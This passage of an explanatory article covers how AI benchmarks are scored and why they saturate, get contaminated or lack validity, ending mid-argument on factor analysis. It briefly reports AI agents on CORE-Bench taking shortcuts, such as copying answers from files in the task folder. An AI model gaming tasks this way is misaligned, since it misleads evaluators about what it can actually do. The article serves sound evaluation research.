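# Designing new evaluations to cover the limitations of existing AI benchmarks

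## How AI benchmarks work and how they stop being informative

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. It is one kind of *evaluation*, which is any procedure that measures what an AI system can or will do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove in a surface used as a reference point for elevations.

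Researchers have long built benchmarks by splitting data into a training set, which developers may use however they like, and a test set, which is used to rank everyone's models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls this "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, the test sets should have been locked away, but researchers put them on the internet, and the rankings held up surprisingly well for years. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the deep-learning revolution to that result.

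Benchmark scores now influence important decisions. Developers consult them when deciding whether to release a model and when writing risk reports, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model. NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance on running benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and expects the guidance to inform procurement. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

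A developer comparing this month's model with last month's needs benchmark scores only to rank them reliably, while a hospital needs the same scores to show whether a system will do the job. As Koyejo puts it in *Compass and certificate*, a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that anything is ready for use.

### From one item to a leaderboard

A benchmark is made up of *items*, each a single question or task. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reproduces a short item from a benchmark with a mathematics section. The task is to find the angle at C in a triangle ABC where the angle at A is 93° and the exterior angle at B is 130°. An exterior angle equals the sum of the two interior angles opposite it, so the answer is 130° − 93° = 37°. The benchmark's makers store "37°" in an *answer key*, write several hundred more similar items, and publish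 the collection.

An evaluator puts the item in a prompt, the text that goes to the model. The prompt might tell the model to reason step by step and to put its answer on the last line. A program then finds the answer in the reply, compares it with the answer key and records a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. The program can mark a correct answer wrong, for example if it looks for "37" and the model wrote "thirty-seven".

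The *grader* is whatever scores an answer as 1 or 0. For geometry, an answer key is enough. For computer code, the grader is usually a set of software tests that run the model's program and check what it does. Essays, legal memos and designs need a person, or a second language model with a list of criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of ten governments' evaluation bodies, advises evaluators to check any model grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

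Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent needs a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it those tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A published score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that changing only the scaffold shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

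Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each item several times and average the results. They may also report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. For example, a model with an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at every item has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%.

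A model's score is its average over all items, and a *leaderboard* lists models' scores from highest to lowest. Scores on the same leaderboard don't always come from the same test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reviews developers' own reports on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 items. Anthropic used 489 of them for one model and all 500 for later ones, and averaged over 5 attempts, then 25, then 5 again. OpenAI used a subset of 477. Some reports also include a *human baseline*, the score or time of people who tried the same tasks, which also depends on who took part and under what conditions.

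### How precise a score is

Suppose a model gets 80% on 500 items. Another 500 items of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different figure, and the *standard error* estimates how different. For items that score 1 or 0, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Here, s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. With s = 0.8 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.16 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

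On a 500-item benchmark, a model that scores 81% has solved five more items than one that scores 80%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, and a one-point lead would mean very little. But both models answered the same items and tend to miss the same ones, so Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which removes some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.8 points, still nearly twice the lead.

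The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for benchmarks of four sizes. The three largest are real benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions), SWE-bench Verified (500 coding tasks) and MMLU (14,042 exam questions).

| Number of items | Score of 50% | Score of 80% | Score of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 198 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

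The standard error of a benchmark score shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Epoch AI ran into this limit when it tested one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Testing a model on each item several times makes its score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where item difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts at each item cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one attempt, and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of items. The standard error is also larger when items come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage,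 the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

The formula describes uncertainty about a wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact items in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the items that could have been used instead. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most leaderboard readers care about generalized accuracy, so its larger error is the right one for them.

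### The faults that new designs try to fix

The standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from which items happened to be sampled, so a benchmark with ten thousand items and tiny error bars can still be misleading. Most of the newer designs address one or more of six faults.

*Saturation* is the state in which the best models score near the ceiling and the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. If three models score 97%, 98% and 98% on 500 items, about five items separate the best from the worst. Most new benchmarks get there within months, by the account in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

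*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's items or solutions appear in a model's training data. Developers now train on text from across the web, so outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later.

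A benchmark has narrow *coverage* when its items represent only a small part of the ability or work it is meant to measure. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, objects to a claim of 87% on "graduate-level reasoning" because the claim was based on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in three fields.

Wrong answer keys and faulty graders penalise correct work or reward mistakes. Land and Bikel found an item on Japanese business etiquette in which the preferred answer states that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Ganhotra describes software tests that reject a working repair because its helper function has a different name from the one in the reference solution. Such errors spread because makers of new benchmarks often copy items and keys from old ones.

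An average score does not measure consistency. A model that scores 80% may always solve the same 400 of 500 items, or it may have an 80% chance of solving each one, and the difference matters to anyone relying on the model. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for the table problems.

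Lastly, a system may earn a score without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, called the *construct*. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a test in which agents must collect data through a deliberately unreliable interface. The leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a rule-based program without a language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, deleted duplicates and assembled the final report, which left the model little to do. The grader checked the report's form but not whether its figures were correct. A benchmark has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores reflect the construct, and *criterion validity* to the extent that they predict an independent outcome, such as success at real work.

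### Why the faults are hard to fix one at a time

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one makes the answers harder to mark. When Land and Bikel searched seven benchmarks for wrong answer keys, they used a strong language model to judge which keys were right. For GPQA-Diamond, they skipped this check and counted every key as correct, because settling a dispute over one of its questions takes an expert in the field. Using models as graders does not solve this problem. Hardt notes that model graders favour their own output, and that once the model being tested is at least as good as its grader, the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

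Wrong keys also distort scores most near the top of the scale. If ten keys out of 500 are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 98%, and a score of 99% is a reason for suspicion. Land and Bikel applied this idea by measuring how often models agreed with keys they had flagged as wrong. One model, built to rate other models' answers, agreed 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. They suspect either contamination or too much tuning to one benchmark, but cannot tell which from their data. Wrong keys can hide real failures too, because people attribute the last few missed items to noise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up items from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that the best models of the time still failed some elementary word problems.

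NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to guard against contamination. A *private test set* keeps items out of training data, but outsiders cannot inspect them for wrong answer keys, narrow coverage or loopholes. This drawback is most serious when the developer owns the test. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, and Ganhotra complains that the company disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how anyone had vetted it.

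Realistic tasks promise better coverage, but they are expensive because someone has to collect the work, build a computing environment in which an agent can do it, and pay people to judge the results. OpenAI used a subset of 477 items because it could not get the other 23 to run reliably on its own systems. High costs also limit the number of tasks, which makes scores less precise. With 50 tasks and a score of 50%, the 95% interval is nearly 28 points wide, as the top row of the table shows. Automatic grading lowers the cost, but NAAIMES warns that it also pulls evaluators towards tasks a machine can score easily, and so away from realism.

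Benchmarks stop being informative partly because of their scoring rules, and harder tasks don't fix this. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks, most of which reduce hours of work to a single pass or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differed by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. On ALE-Bench, the tasks' contest scores distinguished the top ten agents, but the agents tied when Hu graded them only on whether they had beaten the median human. Hu proposes keeping the tasks and giving graded credit. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass or fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests had discarded.

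## How quickly benchmarks saturate

Benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, according to Epoch AI, though some saturate within months. When GPQA-Diamond came out in November 2023, the best model, GPT-4, scored 38.8%. Within about two years, Grok 4 had scored 87.7%, and four other models were less than five points behind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) responds to saturation by placing many benchmarks on one combined scale.

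Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected those scores for their ICML paper *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language-model benchmarks. They wanted to know which kinds of benchmark saturate sooner and whether the usual precautions make any difference.

### How the study chose its benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks in total. The team kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, consisted only of text, and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, size and answer format, and who wrote its items. A second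 person reviewed every entry.

The five-report rule leaves out any benchmark that saturated so fast that developers dropped it. The study also reports only what share of benchmarks were saturated when the team looked at the leaderboards, not how long each one took to saturate.

### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated only if its top models are statistically tied and close to the ceiling. If they are tied but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*. Stagnation can end, and Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give an example in their conference slides: models had similar scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, until a new kind of model pulled ahead.

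In practice, the study could not separate closeness to the ceiling from ties among the top models. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, partly because wrong answer keys can hold it below 100%, so the team used the best score so far instead. This puts the best model at the ceiling by definition, so only the test for ties can affect the result. The study rated LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, as almost completely saturated, although its top scores were about 79%.

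A tie at 79% might still be permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) reused the study's data and added seven writing benchmarks. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, but most of the writing benchmarks had saturated well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to a reliability ceiling on every task, equal to the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. A proof is right or wrong given the problem, while the best short story depends on the reader's tastes, which are not in the prompt. The scores fit this theory, but they would look much the same if the writing graders were noisy or the leading models had learned to write alike.

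### The saturation index step by step

The study's measure of saturation runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, the best model scores 80%, and the fifth-best scores 77%.

1. Reduce the number of items to an *effective size*, its square root: n_eff = n^0.5 = √500 ≈ 22.4.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models: SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff ) = √( (0.160 + 0.177) / 22.4 ) ≈ 0.123, or 12.3 percentage points.
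3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get the normalised gap: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE = 0.03 / 0.123 ≈ 0.24.
4. Convert this to the index: S = exp(−R²) ≈ 0.94.

An index of 0.9 or more is "very high", 0.7 to 0.9 is "high", 0.3 to 0.7 is "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 is "low", and anything below 0.01 is "very low". The example is therefore "very high".

The first step, taking the square root of the number of items, is unusual. The ordinary formula for a standard error uses all 500 items, but Akhtar and colleagues use the smaller number so that the index doesn't depend too heavily on a benchmark's size. With all 500 items, the standard error falls to 2.6 points, R rises to 1.16 and the index drops to 0.26, which is "low". With the square root, a benchmark with scores like these counts as highly saturated until the first and fifth models are about 7 points apart, compared with about 1.6 points if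 every item were counted.

The team's sensitivity table compares the two versions. They rank the benchmarks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same band. None of the five cases the paper works through in detail would keep its band. The last column below applies the same formulas to the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with all items counted |
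|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly replaced questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Counting every item doesn't give sensible labels either. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five items, yet saturation is labeled "low". The index is more trustworthy for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for deciding how many are saturated.

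### Which benchmarks saturate

On the published index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated. This is the study's closest measure of speed, and it agrees with Epoch AI's range of one to three years.

Older benchmarks were only slightly more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, and the average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. The trend was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls it suggestive but not evidence of a law of benchmark ageing. Akhtar and colleagues rely more on a regression on all the properties together, in which age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. The regression accounts for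 88% of the variation in the index, but with nine kinds of property and only 60 benchmarks, it may not fit new benchmarks as well.

Developers stop reporting results on tests they consider saturated, so the top five scores on an old leaderboard may belong to models that are no longer the best. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. It also cautions that a developer may omit a benchmark because of cost or marketing, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation.

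The effect of size is partly built into the index, because extra items shrink the standard error and so lower the index even if no score changes. If the benchmark in the worked example had 10,000 items instead of 500, scores of 80% and 77% would give an index of 0.77 instead of 0.94. The practical advice still holds, because a larger test can detect smaller differences. But the correlation is weak evidence that models take longer to master large benchmarks.

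Several features that designers might expect to slow saturation made no detectable difference. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice. The 14 that generate items from templates did not differ significantly from the 46 that don't. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Often-cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age.

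Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert-designed benchmarks that remained unsaturated after years of use. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were generally older, and experts tend to write harder questions, so authorship may not be the cause. Expert authorship also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last. The paper's example annotations include two expert-written benchmarks: MATH-500, which has a saturation index of 0.92, and GPQA-Diamond, whose top five scores give an index of about 0.8.

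### Whether private test sets last longer

Akhtar and colleagues compared 52 public benchmarks with 8 private ones and found no meaningful difference in the index. They rejected the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, which would be expected if private test sets stay out of training data. Their slides list the protective effect of private test sets as a myth.

The study found no benefit from keeping benchmarks private, but eight private benchmarks are too few to show that there is none. If four of the eight were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 16% to 84%. That range would be consistent with private benchmarks saturating much later than public ones, or much sooner.

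*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of "private" benchmark: public questions with unpublished answers, datasets open only to researchers, and datasets that only the owner can see. A developer can still train on public questions by working out the answers. Even a closed dataset can leak during testing, because testing a model on the developer's servers requires sending the questions there. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) counts this leakage among the main weaknesses of private benchmarks.

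A talk abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argues that contamination becomes impossible if the items are never released, the tests run under controlled conditions and the makers keep refreshing the set. This may well be right, but a benchmark can saturate without contamination. Models may get better at the task, or developers may train on similar problems once they know what the test is like. Akhtar and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. A private test set can therefore prevent contamination and still fail to distinguish between models. It also makes results harder to trust, a drawback that Truong, Wang and colleagues weigh against the protection it gives. A fairer test of whether secrecy delays saturation would be to publish a random half of a new benchmark, hide the other half, and follow the scores on both.

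### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as harmful only when it hides differences or weaknesses that the test is too small, noisy or narrow to detect. A leaderboard alone can't show whether models have mastered the task or the test is missing such differences and weaknesses.

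*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines one case, CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent gets the code and data behind a published scientific paper and must reproduce the results. When agents neared the maximum score, the team read their logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could copy from files in the folder. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

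The team then removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added new ones. The best agent scored 100% on the resulting 39 tasks, and several others missed only one. Two agents scored 100% on a further 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the original had not covered, and the top five were statistically indistinguishable. The exact original scores had been unreliable, but the agents could do most of this work. The samples are small, so a score of 38 out of 39 has a 95% interval from 86.8% to 99.5%.

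### Refreshing and retiring tests

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to publish error estimates and the spread of the leading scores along with the best result. They also recommend larger test sets, separate results for sub-skills, regular updates, and criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark once its saturation index stays high. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel warn that governments often can't update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the tests become outdated. They consider saturation most dangerous on a benchmark with known faults, because officials may conclude that models have an ability nobody has properly tested. They want a live index of saturation, though it would be only as reliable as the leaderboards it draws on.

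A retirement rule based on the index alone would remove LiveBench while the best models were still failing about a fifth of it, so the rule also needs the study's second condition, a score near the ceiling. Regular updates do not always prevent saturation, since LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new problems and both were highly saturated. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* adds that public replacements soon end up in training data, and that constant replacement makes it hard to track progress over time.

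Nadgir and colleagues object to replacing each saturated test with a harder one, as happened when SWE-bench gave way to SWE-bench Pro. They kept using the repaired CORE-Bench, but to study the effect of scaffolds and the reliability of agents' confidence. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in one scaffold and 51.3% in another. Across repeated runs of five agents, the average success rate was 93%, but the average stated confidence was only 32.1%, and it predicted failures no better than chance. Both findings could help a hospital or company choose an agent, but neither appears in a ranking of top scores.

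Saturated items may help to predict performance on harder ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs and several other groups, tested this. The researchers took items that the three strongest earlier models had all solved, and kept only the newer models' correct solutions, so that scores could not distinguish the newer models. A language model compared these solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict each newer model's ability on harder items. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was about a fifth of that from a baseline that assigned every new model the earlier models' average ability.

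The method is less reliable over longer periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out long chains of working before they answer.

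## What would show that an evaluation is valid

A benchmark can be far from saturated and still support the wrong conclusion. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are the ones trained on that site. The scores are repeatable, but they reflect memorised solutions, so they don't show that the models can code.

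Adding more items from the same site would not help, because most people who read a coding score also want to know about other kinds of programming.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats validity as a property of the claim someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. It quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". For example, if a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

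A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. A claim about accuracy on textbook questions is the easiest to support, since the evaluator can test the model on them directly. If only olympiad scores are available, the evaluator has to show that they predict textbook scores. A claim about "mathematical reasoning" needs the most evidence, because nobody can observe reasoning directly and any one test captures only part of it.

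### The five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues take five kinds of validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests.

| Kind | What it concerns | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the whole ability and nothing irrelevant | Experts map the field and compare the map with the items |
| Criterion | Whether scores match or predict an outcome measured independently | Correlations with an established exam; follow-up studies of real work |
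| Construct | Whether scores reflect the ability itself | Correlations with tests of the same and of different abilities; factor analysis |
| External | Whether results hold in other formats, places and times | Repeat tests under changed conditions |
| Consequential | Whether decisions based on the scores turn out well | Audits of the effects; reports from the people affected |

Criterion validity often gives the most convincing evidence, but it requires a trustworthy outcome to compare scores with. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that anyone who already had a perfect measure of reasoning would not need the benchmark. Some evaluators compare benchmark scores with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but those votes may not measure a model's quality.

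Consequential validity is the most disputed of the five. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. By that definition, a valid test could still have harmful effects. Stanford AIMS Lab adopts Borsboom's definition but still collects all five kinds of evidence, because scores alone are not enough to establish what caused them.

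However validity is defined, benchmark results can have large effects. A 1987 benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the best AI speech recognition was no better than simple statistical methods. Quanta Magazine credits this result with helping to bring on an "AI winter", in which funding dried up. Stanford University (2025) reports that developers still rely on benchmark scores when they allocate money and research effort, so a faulty test can lead them to spend both on weaker models.

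### One claim checked against all five

Someone might claim that a model reasons like a graduate scientist because it scores 90% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues examine several claims that people base on GPQA, using only the evidence in the benchmark's own paper.

The content is good but incomplete. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge. But graduate scientists also form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret messy data, and they work in many fields besides these three. Salaudeen and colleagues would also like a systematic map of topics within the three fields, because the selection rules may have left some out.

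On criterion validity, the GPQA paper compares models with human experts on the same questions, but nobody had checked whether the scores predict any later results. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest comparing GPQA scores with results on real graduate exams, then following the models' performance in scientific work. Saturation makes such a study harder. If every model scores between 88% and 92%, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, even if the test was once a good predictor.

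The claim is weakest on construct validity. A high score could come from reasoning, from a large store of facts, or from having seen similar questions. GPQA tried to rule out simple fact-finding by giving non-experts access to Google, but they also had a time limit, which complicates the comparison with a model. The multiple-choice format can also raise scores. Each question has four options, so a model that knew 87% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 90%. Format can lower scores too. Epoch AI found that three older models scored 13% to 15% on GPQA-Diamond, although random guessing gives 25%. They had failed to write their answers in the required form, so their scores were poor evidence of their scientific ability.

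The 90% may also fail to hold outside the original test conditions. When Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, which it attributed to different settings. Evaluators don't agree on how random a model's output should be. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one popular benchmarking program sets the "temperature", which controls randomness, to 0, while others use 0.5 or 1.0. If a score can change by ten points on identical questions, evaluators can't safely assume that it carries over to open-ended questions, let alone to a laboratory.

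The consequences depend on who believes the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues worry that an employer might replace people with a system that is only good at structured multiple-choice problems. Evidence of such consequences would come from workplaces that had acted on the score, so it cannot be included in the paper that introduces the benchmark.

A narrower claim, that the model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, needs less evidence because the test measures this directly. Evaluators still need to check that the questions represent the three fields and that the score stays similar with other question sets and prompts, but they don't need to show that it predicts something else or reflects a hidden ability.

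### How often benchmark papers supply the evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to assess how well their makers had handled construct validity. The team started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that clearly didn't qualify, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded how it defined the ability being tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its conclusions.

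Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. But the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) to be contested, as with "harmlessness", so about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third compared results with a similar benchmark, and about a third with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most of these papers can't tell whether one model's lead over another is more than chance.

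These figures describe what papers reported, not how valid the benchmarks are. The 53.4% includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The coding also involved judgement, and two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper and everything since 2024. However, *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits still find frequent validity flaws in widely used agent benchmarks.

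Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. **Define the ability.** State what it includes and excludes, and score its parts separately.
2. **Measure only that ability.** About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, which can defeat a model that knows the answer. Makers can test formatting separately or allow retries.
3. **Choose representative items.** The AIME mathematics exam bans calculators, so its authors pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's success there would not predict how it handles larger numbers.
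4. **Acknowledge reused data.** Explain what changed from the older benchmark and compare results on the two.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** Test for it and hold some items back.
6. **Compare models statistically.** Justify the number of items and report the uncertainty of every main score.
7. **Analyse the errors.** Find out whether models fail because they lack the ability or for some other reason.
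8. **Justify the validity.** Set out the reasoning that leads from the definition to the tasks, the scoring and the final claim.

Bean and colleagues try their checklist on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its makers wrote from scratch. The makers had noticed that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning, so they gave their model a calculator. They had not analysed errors, and when other researchers later wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that its makers should have explained how this relates to "logical reasoning". They have since put an interactive version of the checklist on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* page.

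The checklist is useful for finding omissions, but a benchmark could satisfy every item and still measure the wrong thing. The second and eighth recommendations in particular require evidence that can come only from the scores.

### What correlations between scores can show

If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*. Scores should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called *discriminant validity*. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example that GSM8K scores should correlate more closely with scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, than with scores on a test of common sense.

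Scores on two tests can correlate for reasons other than a shared ability, such as a shared format. In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several abilities by several methods and comparing all the correlations. For example, an evaluator could test reasoning and history, each with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If scores on the multiple-choice reasoning test correlate with scores on the open-ended one, that is evidence that both measure reasoning. If they correlate more strongly with scores on the multiple-choice history test, they probably reflect skill at multiple choice more than reasoning.

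Stanford AIMS Lab writes this problem as an equation for the score of model *i* on item *j*:

Y_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j N_i + z_ij

Here, θ is the ability the test is meant to measure, N is an unwanted influence such as a preference for option A, and z is whatever is peculiar to that model and item. The weights λ and γ give the strength of each influence on the item. Noise in z tends to average out over many items, but N affects many items at once, so a longer test only measures the mixture of θ and N more precisely. If the evaluator knows what N is, a simple remedy can work, such as shuffling the answer options. If the evaluator doesn't know, a single benchmark can't separate N from θ.

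*Factor analysis* applies the same idea inside a benchmark. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, calculates how strongly the items correlate, and looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations. If one factor explains most of the pattern, a single overall score is a fair summary. If it takes several, the score probably mixes different abilities, and the benchmark's makers should report them separately.

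Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field can't properly show that an evaluation is valid until evaluators publish results for each item, which makers of educational tests have long recorded. They demonstrate how to use such data with public results from 66 older models on 567 questions from MMLU, and from 72 newer models on 1,000 questions from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. They measure how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and look for distinct abilities within the benchmarks. A question that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones may have an error in its answer key. The team has started a public collection of item-level results, called OpenEval, to make this work easier.

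Factor analysis has a limit that more data won't remove, which a small example shows. Suppose that many models take two mathematics tests and two coding tests. Scores on tests in the same subject correlate at 0.64, and scores across subjects at 0.32. There are at least two explanations:

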